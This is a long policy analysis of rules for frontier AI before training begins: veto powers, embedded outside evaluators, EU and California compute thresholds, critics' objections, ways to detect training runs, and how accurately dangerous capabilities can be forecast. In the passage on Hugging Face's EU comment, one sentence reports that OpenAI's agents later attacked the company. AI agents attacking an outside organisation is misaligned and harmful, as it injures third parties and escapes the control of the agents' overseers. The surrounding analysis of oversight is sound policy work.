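OpenAI's vetoes are the clearest power to stop a training run, because a single reviewer can block it, whereas under the company's 2025 framework advisers had to persuade senior management. But a manager must still be willing to veto a run for which colleagues have reserved thousands of chips, and all the named reviewers work for OpenAI, which wants the model.

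Outsiders have more access than they used to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access much like an employee's. They could examine a plan before training and later compare it with what happened. Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviews of its risk reports, and requires one if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board, and they have 30 days to comment. Any criticism of a decision to continue may come after the company has made it.

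### Thresholds that several companies could share

Each company's checkpoints depend partly on what its competitors do, as Anthropic has explicitly said. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now favour common rules. Amodei wants legislation that requires risk assessments, testing and audits, and limits the speed of AI development. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders put forward their own proposals hours after he published his. Under OpenAI's proposals, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to exceed a set capability threshold. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce this.

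OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. A model that gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one in eight each time has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity has an advantage for a rule that applies before a model crosses a threshold, because developers can usually predict it better than a skill such as hacking. Like a model's overall error rate, it tends to fall smoothly with scale.

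The measure also leaves out much of what makes recent models capable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could forecast its next model's perplexity almost exactly and still be surprised by what the model can do after reinforcement learning. Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI has published values for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

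## The case for regulating release and use instead of training

Some critics think rules on training hold developers responsible for a model too early. They want the law to apply when a company offers a model to others, or when someone uses it for something risky. These critics include developers of open models, academics, industry lobbyists and the current US administration.

"Release" doesn't mean the same thing in every proposal. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), by Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, distinguishes releasing a model, which means handing over the model itself, from deploying it in a product or online service. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly deploy their models, so a rule on release in this sense would fall mainly on developers who publish their weights. Howard prefers rules on use. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by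 covering any model that a company makes available to a third party.

### A model in training has harmed no one

Howard (2023) points out in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that a model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns other numbers. It can affect the world only once someone connects it to a system that can act, so he concludes that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". The law usually punishes the person who misuses a general-purpose tool rather than its maker. For example, a company can sell a computer without proving that it can't be used to send blackmail threats.

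Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. According to *How should AI be regulated?*, he thinks governments should regulate the blenders and bombs instead of the motors. Bronwyn Howell, a policy analyst, writes in AEI's *Regulating AI* that a drug maker can use contracts to control how others handle its medicine, while an AI developer can test its model but doesn't necessarily control who uses it later.

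Howard would regulate high-risk applications, such as those in medicine, and protect the places where an attacker could do damage. A company that wanted to connect an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose the connection, and some connections would need safety checks first. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, the government would secure the printers. Howard admits this would be a big job, but thinks it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

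His premise doesn't establish that the law should wait for use. Governments regulate how people store explosives, even if those explosives have harmed nobody. Howard also expects people to steal powerful models through blackmail and bribery, and calls the weights trivially easy to copy. Thieves are unlikely to comply with rules that require disclosure at deployment. Howell's point about lost control can also support acting earlier, because the developer has the most control before anyone else has the model.

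The main published reply, by Anderljung and colleagues, is that a model can do harm before release if it is stolen or used internally. Howard responds to a different passage of their paper, which defends testing a model before deployment, so his response doesn't settle what a developer should do before training. His premise that a model is harmless until it is connected to something in the world also fits less well now that some models are trained as agents with access to tools. The strength of Anderljung and colleagues' reply depends on whether such models have done harm before release.

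### Nobody can describe the risks of a model that doesn't exist

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest academic version of this argument. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and to remain under human control. They think policies based on predicting and preventing harm are poorly suited to AI, because its risks are hard to establish before deployment. Establishing them before training would be even harder.

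Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, like the one car insurers have, or a precise model, like the one that gives the odds in poker. AI catastrophes have neither, they say, so estimates of their probability are personal judgements, which can differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and they give licences for developing certain models as an example of such a restriction. In their experience, this political objection motivated many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047.

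Their case is much stronger against estimates of the chance of catastrophe than against forecasts of test scores. A developer that has trained six models of increasing size does have a record of similar events, and can use those models' scores on a set of hacking tasks to predict how a seventh, larger model will score. Whether the prediction is good enough to act on depends on how accurate such forecasts have been.

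Uncertainty can also lead people to support opposite policies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan respond to Derek Thompson, a writer who accepts much of their economic argument. Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because its risks can surprise even its developers, and that the government is therefore justified in stopping companies from selling products it finds too dangerous. But if a rule applies to training, unpredictability is a better argument for requiring strong security before granting a permit than for requiring a forecast.

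### The industry objection to early forecasts

Companies raised a more practical version of this objection while the EU was drafting its Code. The third draft included Measure II.9.2, which the final Code dropped. It would have required a developer to submit detailed information four weeks after notifying the Commission about a model, covering the developer's capability forecasts, the model's potential systemic risks, the risks that might arise during development, and plans for assessing and reducing those risks.

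*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry comment in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the drafters to delete this measure. It argued that these assessments would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture of model reliability", because most would be due before training finished. Post-training and evaluations would later give a much clearer picture.

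This is a fair objection to treating an early assessment as a verdict on the finished model. It's a weaker reason to have no early assessment, because the company has to choose its security before clearer evidence arrives. A forecast can also be useful because it is early, provided that officials read it as a forecast and expect a revised one. According to the comment, companies should apply their safety frameworks throughout development, and this should be enough if a significant risk appeared during pre-training. Under that approach, a company would respond to a danger once it had appeared, while II.9.2 would have required it to tell officials what it expected.

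Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment from March 2025 on the same draft, welcomed the prospect of regular updates to the Code. Hugging Face hoped these would let companies focus on immediate risks instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead. It thought developers could measure and reduce the risk of cyberattacks, but saw no scientific consensus on how to show due diligence for the other three risks on the list. It described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, 16 months before OpenAI's agents attacked the company.

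### Learning from limited release

Several critics think that society learns more about safety by releasing models carefully than by making forecasts. In this approach, called iterative deployment, a company first releases a model to a limited group or with strict filters, then watches how people use it, fixes the problems and widens access. *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), an opinion column in The Irish Times, makes the general case in its title.

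Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, gives a more careful version of this argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026). "You cannot purely think your way to safety", he writes, just as nobody could have invented all of cybersecurity when software was new. His example is Fable, a model that Anthropic released with very strict safeguards. Ball disagreed with some of them but thought caution was probably prudent. He expected Anthropic to learn from large-scale use how to make the model more useful without making it less safe.

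Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose one in every 10,000 harmful requests gets past a model's filter. A company's testers who try 1,000 such requests have a chance of finding the flaw of:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.095, or about 10%

After 50,000 attempts by users, the chance that at least one has succeeded is over 99%. A company that monitors the service well can find and repair the flaw, which no forecast made before training could have identified.

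Kapoor and Narayanan give a historical example from cybersecurity. For years, automated tools that anyone could download were better than people at finding software flaws. Defenders used the same tools as attackers and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was painful, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

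Iterative deployment works best when mistakes are small and the company can correct them. But a user who gets past a model's filters may be trying to build a weapon, and a company that has published a model's weights can't fix every copy. A company also can't learn from releasing a model how well it should have protected that model during training.

Forecasting and limited release are more compatible than the debate suggests. A company that first gives a model to 100 trusted customers has already predicted that wider access might be dangerous. What it learns from those customers should improve its forecast for the next model.

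### Burdens on research and small developers

If every developer needs permission to match the best existing models, the companies that already have those models gain an advantage. Howard fears that the rest of society would get only restricted services while a few companies kept the full models, and that a licensing board could become the most powerful body in the world. He similarly argued in 2024 that if the makers of general-purpose tools are liable for every misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make them (quoted in Willison, 2024).

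Narayanan and Kapoor add that concentration creates its own dangers. When many products depend on one model, an attacker can exploit the same flaw in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If only a few companies can build advanced models, only their staff will have the deep access that some safety research needs.

The usual reply is to exempt smaller developers, as Belfield and the EU Code's chairs intended. Hugging Face doubted that the Code's safety chapter would apply to only a few companies, because small, focused teams, often building on open models, were increasingly reaching state-of-the-art performance.

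A compute threshold works poorly for such teams whether it is high or low. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP this year, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Next year it will take 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so a rule that starts at 10^26 will miss the model. If the government lowers the threshold to catch it, the rule will also cover more small developers and researchers, many of whose models are harmless.

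*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. This would exempt a university laboratory even if it trained an unusually large model, and would let regulators examine what a company does before release, which rules on use would not cover. But it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, so the proposal works only while the most dangerous work requires a large company.

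Sending the EU a compute estimate is far less burdensome than preparing a safety case and waiting for a permit, so the complaint that pre-training requirements favour large firms applies much more strongly to licensing than to prenotification.

### Whether training would move abroad

The critics above argue that controls on training would fail because too many people could train powerful models anyway. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the necessary knowledge is already widespread, and the cost of even the most advanced models is insignificant to a nation state, so limiting who can build them would take unprecedented international coordination. Howard suggested in 2023 that gamers around the world could pool their graphics chips to train open models. A related objection, which none of these critics quite makes, is that strict rules in one country would push training to another.

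In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI and think adversaries can match the most advanced models within months.

Belfield's proposed agreement on advanced chips is one answer, because it treats the chips as the bottleneck. It would work only if inspectors could find large training runs and frontier training continued to need large numbers of chips.

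Another answer is to apply the duty to any company that plans to sell in the market, wherever it trains its models. The EU's duty to notify applies to a company that trains a model in Texas and plans to sell it in France, so the company couldn't avoid the duty by moving its data centre to another country. It would have to give up European customers. This doesn't work on a developer that has no interest in selling there, such as a foreign military.

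Early notice could help even if rivals catch up within months. Suppose a training run takes three months, testing takes two, and similar abilities become widely available four months after release. Defenders would have nine months to prepare if the developer warned them at the start of training, rather than four if they first heard about the model at release. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves support giving defenders more time, through voluntary evaluations before deployment.

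### The US administration's position

The Trump administration officially rejects mandatory licensing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, says the United States refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The voluntary scheme does start before release, since developers can ask the government whether a model still under development falls within the order.

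NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the clause rules out an "FDA for AI", although the order creates a government test of when a model becomes dangerous, which a mandatory regime would need. The clause doesn't rule out such a regime completely, because it limits only what officials can read into one section of the order, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export restrictions to halt access to two Anthropic models.

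Ball calls the result a de facto licensing regime for release. He reports that OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of American companies at the government's request, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Rules on release can therefore be as arbitrary as rules on training. They may also cost companies more, because a company that is denied permission to release a model has already paid to train it. Ball says developers recover much of that cost in the first few months after release.

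The administration has since gone further with voluntary controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies behind the White House Accord agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. They aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The milestones in CNA's report don't include a forecast before training.

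### What the critics would accept

| Critic | Opposes | Accepts or proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Howard | Rules meant to make models safe during development | Rules on risky uses; disclosure when AI is connected to sensitive infrastructure |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Licences to build or distribute models | Transparency, audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| The industry comment on the EU Code | Detailed forecasts for each model soon after notification | Safety frameworks during development; a report at release |
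| Ball | Rules centred on individual models | Audits of companies, including their internal AI research |
| The White House | Mandatory licensing under its June order | Voluntary talks about models under development |

Howard comes closest to rejecting every duty before training, because he thinks development can't be harmful. The industry comment proposes removing the forecasts but doesn't object to notifying the Commission, so it is the closest to accepting notice without approval. Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss prenotification, but they support early-warning systems, which could include notice of planned training runs. They are more sceptical of monitoring data centres, which they expect to become less practical as training gets cheaper.

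The administration's position changed the most during 2026. According to Ball, a draft executive order leaked about seven months before his June essay dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". By June, Holland & Knight lawyers Austin and Barsky (2026) saw a notable shift from a nearly hands-off approach, which they described in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*.

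Ball's own position has changed less. He opposed SB 1047 but came to support SB 53, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him. In his June essay he offers a "mea culpa" for not countering the administration's complacent advisers more forcefully while he worked there, but he had been warning about catastrophic risk for nearly two years. He now suggests that governments could require the largest laboratories to get certificates from private auditors, who would also examine how the laboratories use AI to build more powerful AI. He wrote this shortly before joining OpenAI, which has backed the broad idea. An auditor could review a company's plans before a training run, but Ball doesn't propose requiring the auditor's approval before the run starts.

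## Whether the start of training can be defined and checked

Any duty that applies before training, whether a short notice or a licence, needs a deadline and a test for which runs it covers. The EU and California both use training compute as the test. This works well when a developer trains one large model from scratch and then stops, but frontier developers now keep training the same model in stages. Outsiders also have few ways to check what a developer plans to do next.

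### When a run starts

The European Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run. In practice, that start is the first weight update the developer intends to keep.

There is good reason not to count earlier trial runs as the start of training, because developers base their forecasts on trial models and would have no evidence for a forecast due before the first trial. But a developer could call the opening weeks of a large run an experiment and, if the results were good, continue from the same weights. The Commission partly closes this gap by requiring a developer that builds on existing weights to count the compute that produced them. The compute total would then be correct, but the notice could still arrive weeks late.

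Resumed runs are harder to classify. When chips fail during a large run, engineers reload the last saved copy of the weights and continue, which shouldn't require a new notice each time. But a developer that stops for six months, then returns with new data and twice the compute, is doing something much closer to starting a new run. A sensible test is whether the plan has changed, for example whether the developer now expects to use more compute than it told the regulator.

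Reinforcement learning makes the start of training hardest to define. A developer can take a base model it finished last year and spend months training it on new tasks. The model may become much more capable even though no large pre-training run has started.

### A run that crosses the threshold months later

Take a planned model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token, which in many recent models are only a fraction of the total. The Commission gives its formula, 6 × P × D, for models that use all their weights every time, but it works roughly for the others if P counts only the active ones:

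6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's 10^26. The developer then adds 7 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26. The table assumes that the developer uses 20,000 chips throughout, each running at 40% of its peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and takes no break between stages.

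| Day | What happens | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pre-training starts | 0 |
| 15 | The model passes the EU threshold | 1 × 10^25 |
| 53 | Pre-training ends and reinforcement learning starts | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 146 | The model passes California's threshold | 1 × 10^26 |
| 155 | Reinforcement learning ends | 1.06 × 10^26 |

Under the EU guidelines, the developer's estimate before day 0 should include any post-training it has planned. The developer would have to notify the Commission even without the reinforcement learning, because pre-training alone passes the threshold.

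Under California's SB 53, too, the compute total covers the original run and any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer that had planned the reinforcement learning from the beginning could hardly deny that it "initiated the training" of a frontier model on day 0. But a developer might decide on the extra training only on day 50, after seeing good results. A duty to forecast before day 0 would then have missed the model, because the developer had not planned a frontier model when training began.

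The EU guidelines contain a rule that could solve this, although the Commission wrote it for companies that modify another company's model. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

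For the model above, a third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An outside company that carried out the same reinforcement learning would therefore have to notify the Commission, while the original developer would not have to notify it again, even though the model would change in the same way. Lawmakers could remove this discrepancy by treating any stage that adds more than a third as a new start, whoever does the training. The Commission believes few modifications are that large yet.

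### Capability that the count leaves out

An accurate compute total can still be a poor measure of what a model can do. Suppose a developer distils its large model into a small one with 30 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. The training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The large model generates 1 trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per active parameter for each token, which adds 8 × 10^23. The total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the EU threshold, because the compute used to train the large model doesn't count. If the generated text is publicly accessible, the developer can also leave out the compute used to generate it. The training of reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, can be left out as well.

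Tools and extra inference compute (computation at the time of use) add nothing to the total. If a model has a 1% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, then 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A user with enough money can buy those attempts without anyone starting a training run. The EU Code allows for this in its lighter tests. The trigger points it suggests, in the text the Future of Life Institute reproduces, include inference compute, user access and "affordances", such as the tools a model can use. These tests can catch a change that a rule about the start of training would miss.

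### Too many models, and the wrong ones

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities, but uses it because developers can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number.

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter criticised the EU threshold on the day the Commission published the final text. Their statement, included with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, said that 10^25 FLOP might have been appropriate when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. The Act also compares models with the most advanced ones, a standard that changes as the technology advances, but the compute threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

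The chairs wanted the Commission to update the threshold, give developers a fast way to contest it, or explore criteria other than compute. They have publicly suggested 10^26, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. In February 2026 the Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months and that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

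A higher threshold would reduce the paperwork, but developers would more often cross it only after training had started. With a threshold of 10^26, a developer that planned only the pre-training in the example would have nothing to report on day 0. A higher threshold would also fail to address dangerous models that need little compute. The California Legislature acknowledged this risk in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

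### Spending, capability or the company

SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with a cost of more than $100 million. A spending threshold covers only developers with a lot of money, but a project can also cross it late in training. At $2 per chip-hour, pre-training in the example costs about $51 million and reinforcement learning about $98 million, so the project passes $100 million halfway through the reinforcement learning. A company that owned its chips and valued them at $1 an hour could put the cost of the whole project at $75 million. A law would therefore have to specify the price per chip-hour, for example by using market rates.

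A capability threshold is closer to what lawmakers care about. But before training, a developer can only forecast the model's capabilities, and it could avoid the rule by forecasting low. Lawmakers could prevent this by applying the threshold to models the developer has already finished. Once one of them had reached a given level, the developer would have to file a forecast before every later run above a modest size. A new developer would be exempt until it had finished its first model at that level.

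Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large developers doesn't require a definition of when training starts, because a company can file its plans on a fixed schedule. With monthly filings, a developer would have less time to start a run unannounced than under the Commerce Department's proposed rule, which calls for quarterly notices.

Some proposals combine the tests. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposed federal framework would cover developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and meet a further condition, such as generating over $500 million from AI. Combining tests is probably the most workable choice for a forecasting duty. A company's size or previous models would determine whether it has to file, and planned compute would determine which runs it has to describe. Later training would need no special rule, because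 a large round of reinforcement learning would appear in the next filing like any other run.

### What an outsider could check

Before training, a run consists of a budget, some configuration files and a reservation for chips. Outsiders can detect the reservation most easily.

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider knows the customer, the number of chips and the dates in advance, and a government could require it to report large bookings. These reports would give officials an upper limit on the computation, which for 20,000 chips over 60 days is about 1.0 × 10^26 operations at peak speed. Officials would not know how efficiently the developer would use the chips, or whether it wanted them for training or for serving customers. The developer could also split the booking between several providers, and a developer with its own data centres would not appear in the reports.

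Records of chip sales and exports would also cover those developers. They show which companies have enough hardware for a frontier run, often months before it starts, but not how the companies will use it. Resale can also make the records out of date. An inspector could check how the hardware was used by choosing two saved copies of a model's weights, rerunning the training between them and comparing the result with the later copy. This would help confirm how much compute that stretch of training took, but only after it had happened.

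Electricity use on this scale is difficult to hide. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 20,000 chips need 28 megawatts. The grid operator would know about such a connection before the data centre opened. Once it was running, the pattern of demand might help show when pre-training was under way, because pre-training tends to draw power steadily while customers' use rises and falls over the day. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from customers' use because the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers.

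On-site inspectors could learn far more. With access to the configuration files, they could read the planned parameters and tokens and calculate the compute themselves. They could also examine the trial models behind the developer's forecast. The inspectors would need legal powers and enough expertise to use them. In July 2025 the Code's chairs praised the AI Office's staff but warned that there were too few of them and that no one was responsible for following the frontier of AI development. The chairs recommended creating a foresight unit to do this and supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

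| Method | What it reveals about a planned run | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' reports | Customer, number of chips, dates | Purpose, efficiency, runs in the developer's own data centres |
| Chip records | Who has enough hardware | How and when the owner will use it |
| Data-centre power | Location and maximum scale | Which model the chips will train, if any |
| On-site inspectors | Design, data, compute budget, trial results | Training that managers haven't yet decided on; work at undisclosed sites |
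| Embedded evaluators | Internal plans and the decisions behind them | Whatever the company withholds or redacts |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing to on-site inspectors that the American companies have accepted, though they work by agreement and have no legal powers. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluation on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI followed within days. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as a partner and promised that evaluators could observe models during training and follow decisions about how the company builds them.

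METR began similar work in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Not knowing the architecture could make it harder to check a planned run, because an evaluator who doesn't know the number of parameters can't use the 6 × P × D formula and has to estimate compute from chips and running time. However, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic generally tries to share architecture details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason, though it worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

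The public will learn less than METR does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but it can't veto METR's findings. METR may criticise the redactions publicly without revealing what was redacted. Readers of a METR report might therefore learn that a run was risky without learning how large it was.

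Other evaluators have weaker terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found that Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports from firms it hasn't worked with before. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

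Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with the firm, which further complicates the arrangement. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described a "lopsided power dynamic" between the companies and their evaluators without uniform rules.

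Evaluators also rely on employees to tell them about planned training runs. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it described as violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. OpenAI said at the time that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. If employees think they could lose their jobs for talking to evaluators, an evaluator may hear about a planned run only after it has started.

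A regulator could enforce a duty that applies before training without seeing everything an embedded evaluator sees. The evaluator could confidentially tell the regulator when a run was due to start and whether the planned compute exceeded the threshold, without disclosing the model's design. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so governments can still ask for this kind of report.

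## Whether forecasts made before training are accurate enough

Developers can forecast quite accurately how well a planned model will predict text, but not whether it will be able to carry out a particular attack. Most of the recent forecasts of AI abilities, including dangerous abilities, have underestimated the pace of progress, and a few have overestimated it. These errors matter less if a company uses a forecast to decide when to improve its security than if a government uses it to decide whether a training run may start.

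### Why text prediction is easier to forecast than hacking

During pre-training, engineers measure how well a model predicts text with the training loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, the measure OpenAI favours for shared thresholds. A model with a perplexity of 8 has a loss of about 2.08. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes the usual formula for how the loss falls (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026)):

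L = e + a/P^α + b/D^β

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Developers estimate the other five numbers from small trial runs. The first, e, is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. If α is 0.3, every tenfold increase in parameters halves the second term. Because this pattern holds at every scale, developers can measure it on small models and extend it to a large one.

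OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company successfully predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its results on some programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. The trend on one reasoning test would have misled forecasters, because models had been getting worse as they grew and GPT-4 reversed the decline.

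Loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, and few of them have anything to do with hacking or biology. A model could therefore become much better at finding software flaws while its loss barely changed. Dangerous tasks also tend to have many steps. As an illustration, suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and a model that fails any step fails the whole attack:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
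|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

The model improves steadily at the individual steps, but its chance of completing the attack stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A developer that gave each of its trial models ten attempts would probably see no successes at per-step success rates of 70% or 80%, and might conclude that the danger was remote.

Counting the steps a model completes would give the developer an earlier warning. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small training runs can predict, concludes that carefully chosen measures remove only some of the irregularity. The developer also has to know the steps in advance, and a capable model may find a route nobody thought of.

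### Predicting test scores from smaller models

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 common tests that other researchers had given to language models of different sizes. On 18 of them (39%), scores followed a simple curve as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, fell, rose before falling, varied too much to be useful, or showed no trend.

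Lourie and colleagues counted a test as predictable only if its results fitted one simple kind of curve, so the 39% isn't the success rate of actual forecasts. A developer might be able to forecast results on some of the others. The tests covered subjects such as reading comprehension and common sense rather than hacking. But the study shows that a developer can't assume a curve will work for a new test just because it worked for an old one.

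Small changes in how researchers run an experiment can also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues found that one team's scores on a test of common-sense questions followed a clean curve, while another team's rose and fell. The teams had used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one team's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. A developer could make the same mistake by training trial models whose losses are too similar.

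Forecasts should be more accurate if the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites research by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that the loss corresponds to a model's abilities as long as the pre-training data don't change, even if the architecture does. But developers often change the data to improve the model. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also cites a study in which models with nearly identical losses performed very differently on tasks, so even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave some doubt about what the model could do.

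The accuracy of a forecast also depends on the kind of test. One popular method is to train a "ladder" of increasingly large models and extend the trend in their scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that this works well for multiple-choice tests, where researchers can measure the probability a model gives to the right answer even when it chooses a wrong one. It is less clear how to apply the method to writing code, which has no fixed list of answers. Most serious tests of hacking are more like writing code than answering multiple-choice questions.

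*Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that on some tests, small models do no better than chance, and scores rise only in models trained with a lot of compute. A developer that tested only small models would have no trend from which to forecast a larger model's score on these tests.

Forecasts can be very accurate when a planned run resembles earlier ones. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) predicted, before the full training, how well a model would perform after fine-tuning. They used more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of one 7-billion-parameter model and set aside 370 of them to test their method. The typical error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of the predictions were within 3 points of the true score.

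A company that often fine-tunes the same model could use this method to screen its plans. A frontier developer has a harder problem, because it does only a few large training runs, each meant to go beyond the last. Errors also matter more when the forecast is close to the threshold. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60, an error of 3 points wouldn't change the conclusion for a model forecast to score 40, but a model forecast to score 59 could turn out to be dangerous.

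Even an accurate forecast holds only for the prompts and tools that forecasters assumed. This is partly why Ziosi and colleagues describe frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature.

### How forecasts of AI abilities have turned out

Surveys provide a longer record of forecasts than developers do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts by 421 people with what had happened by the end of 2025. The research organisation AI Digest recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. Many were early in their careers and expected very rapid progress.

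| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

The median forecasts for mathematics and machine-learning research were almost exactly right, and the forecast for fixing software was about 7 points too high. The largest error was on hacking, where forecasters expected scores to rise by 27 points and they rose by 47. Some forecasters had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

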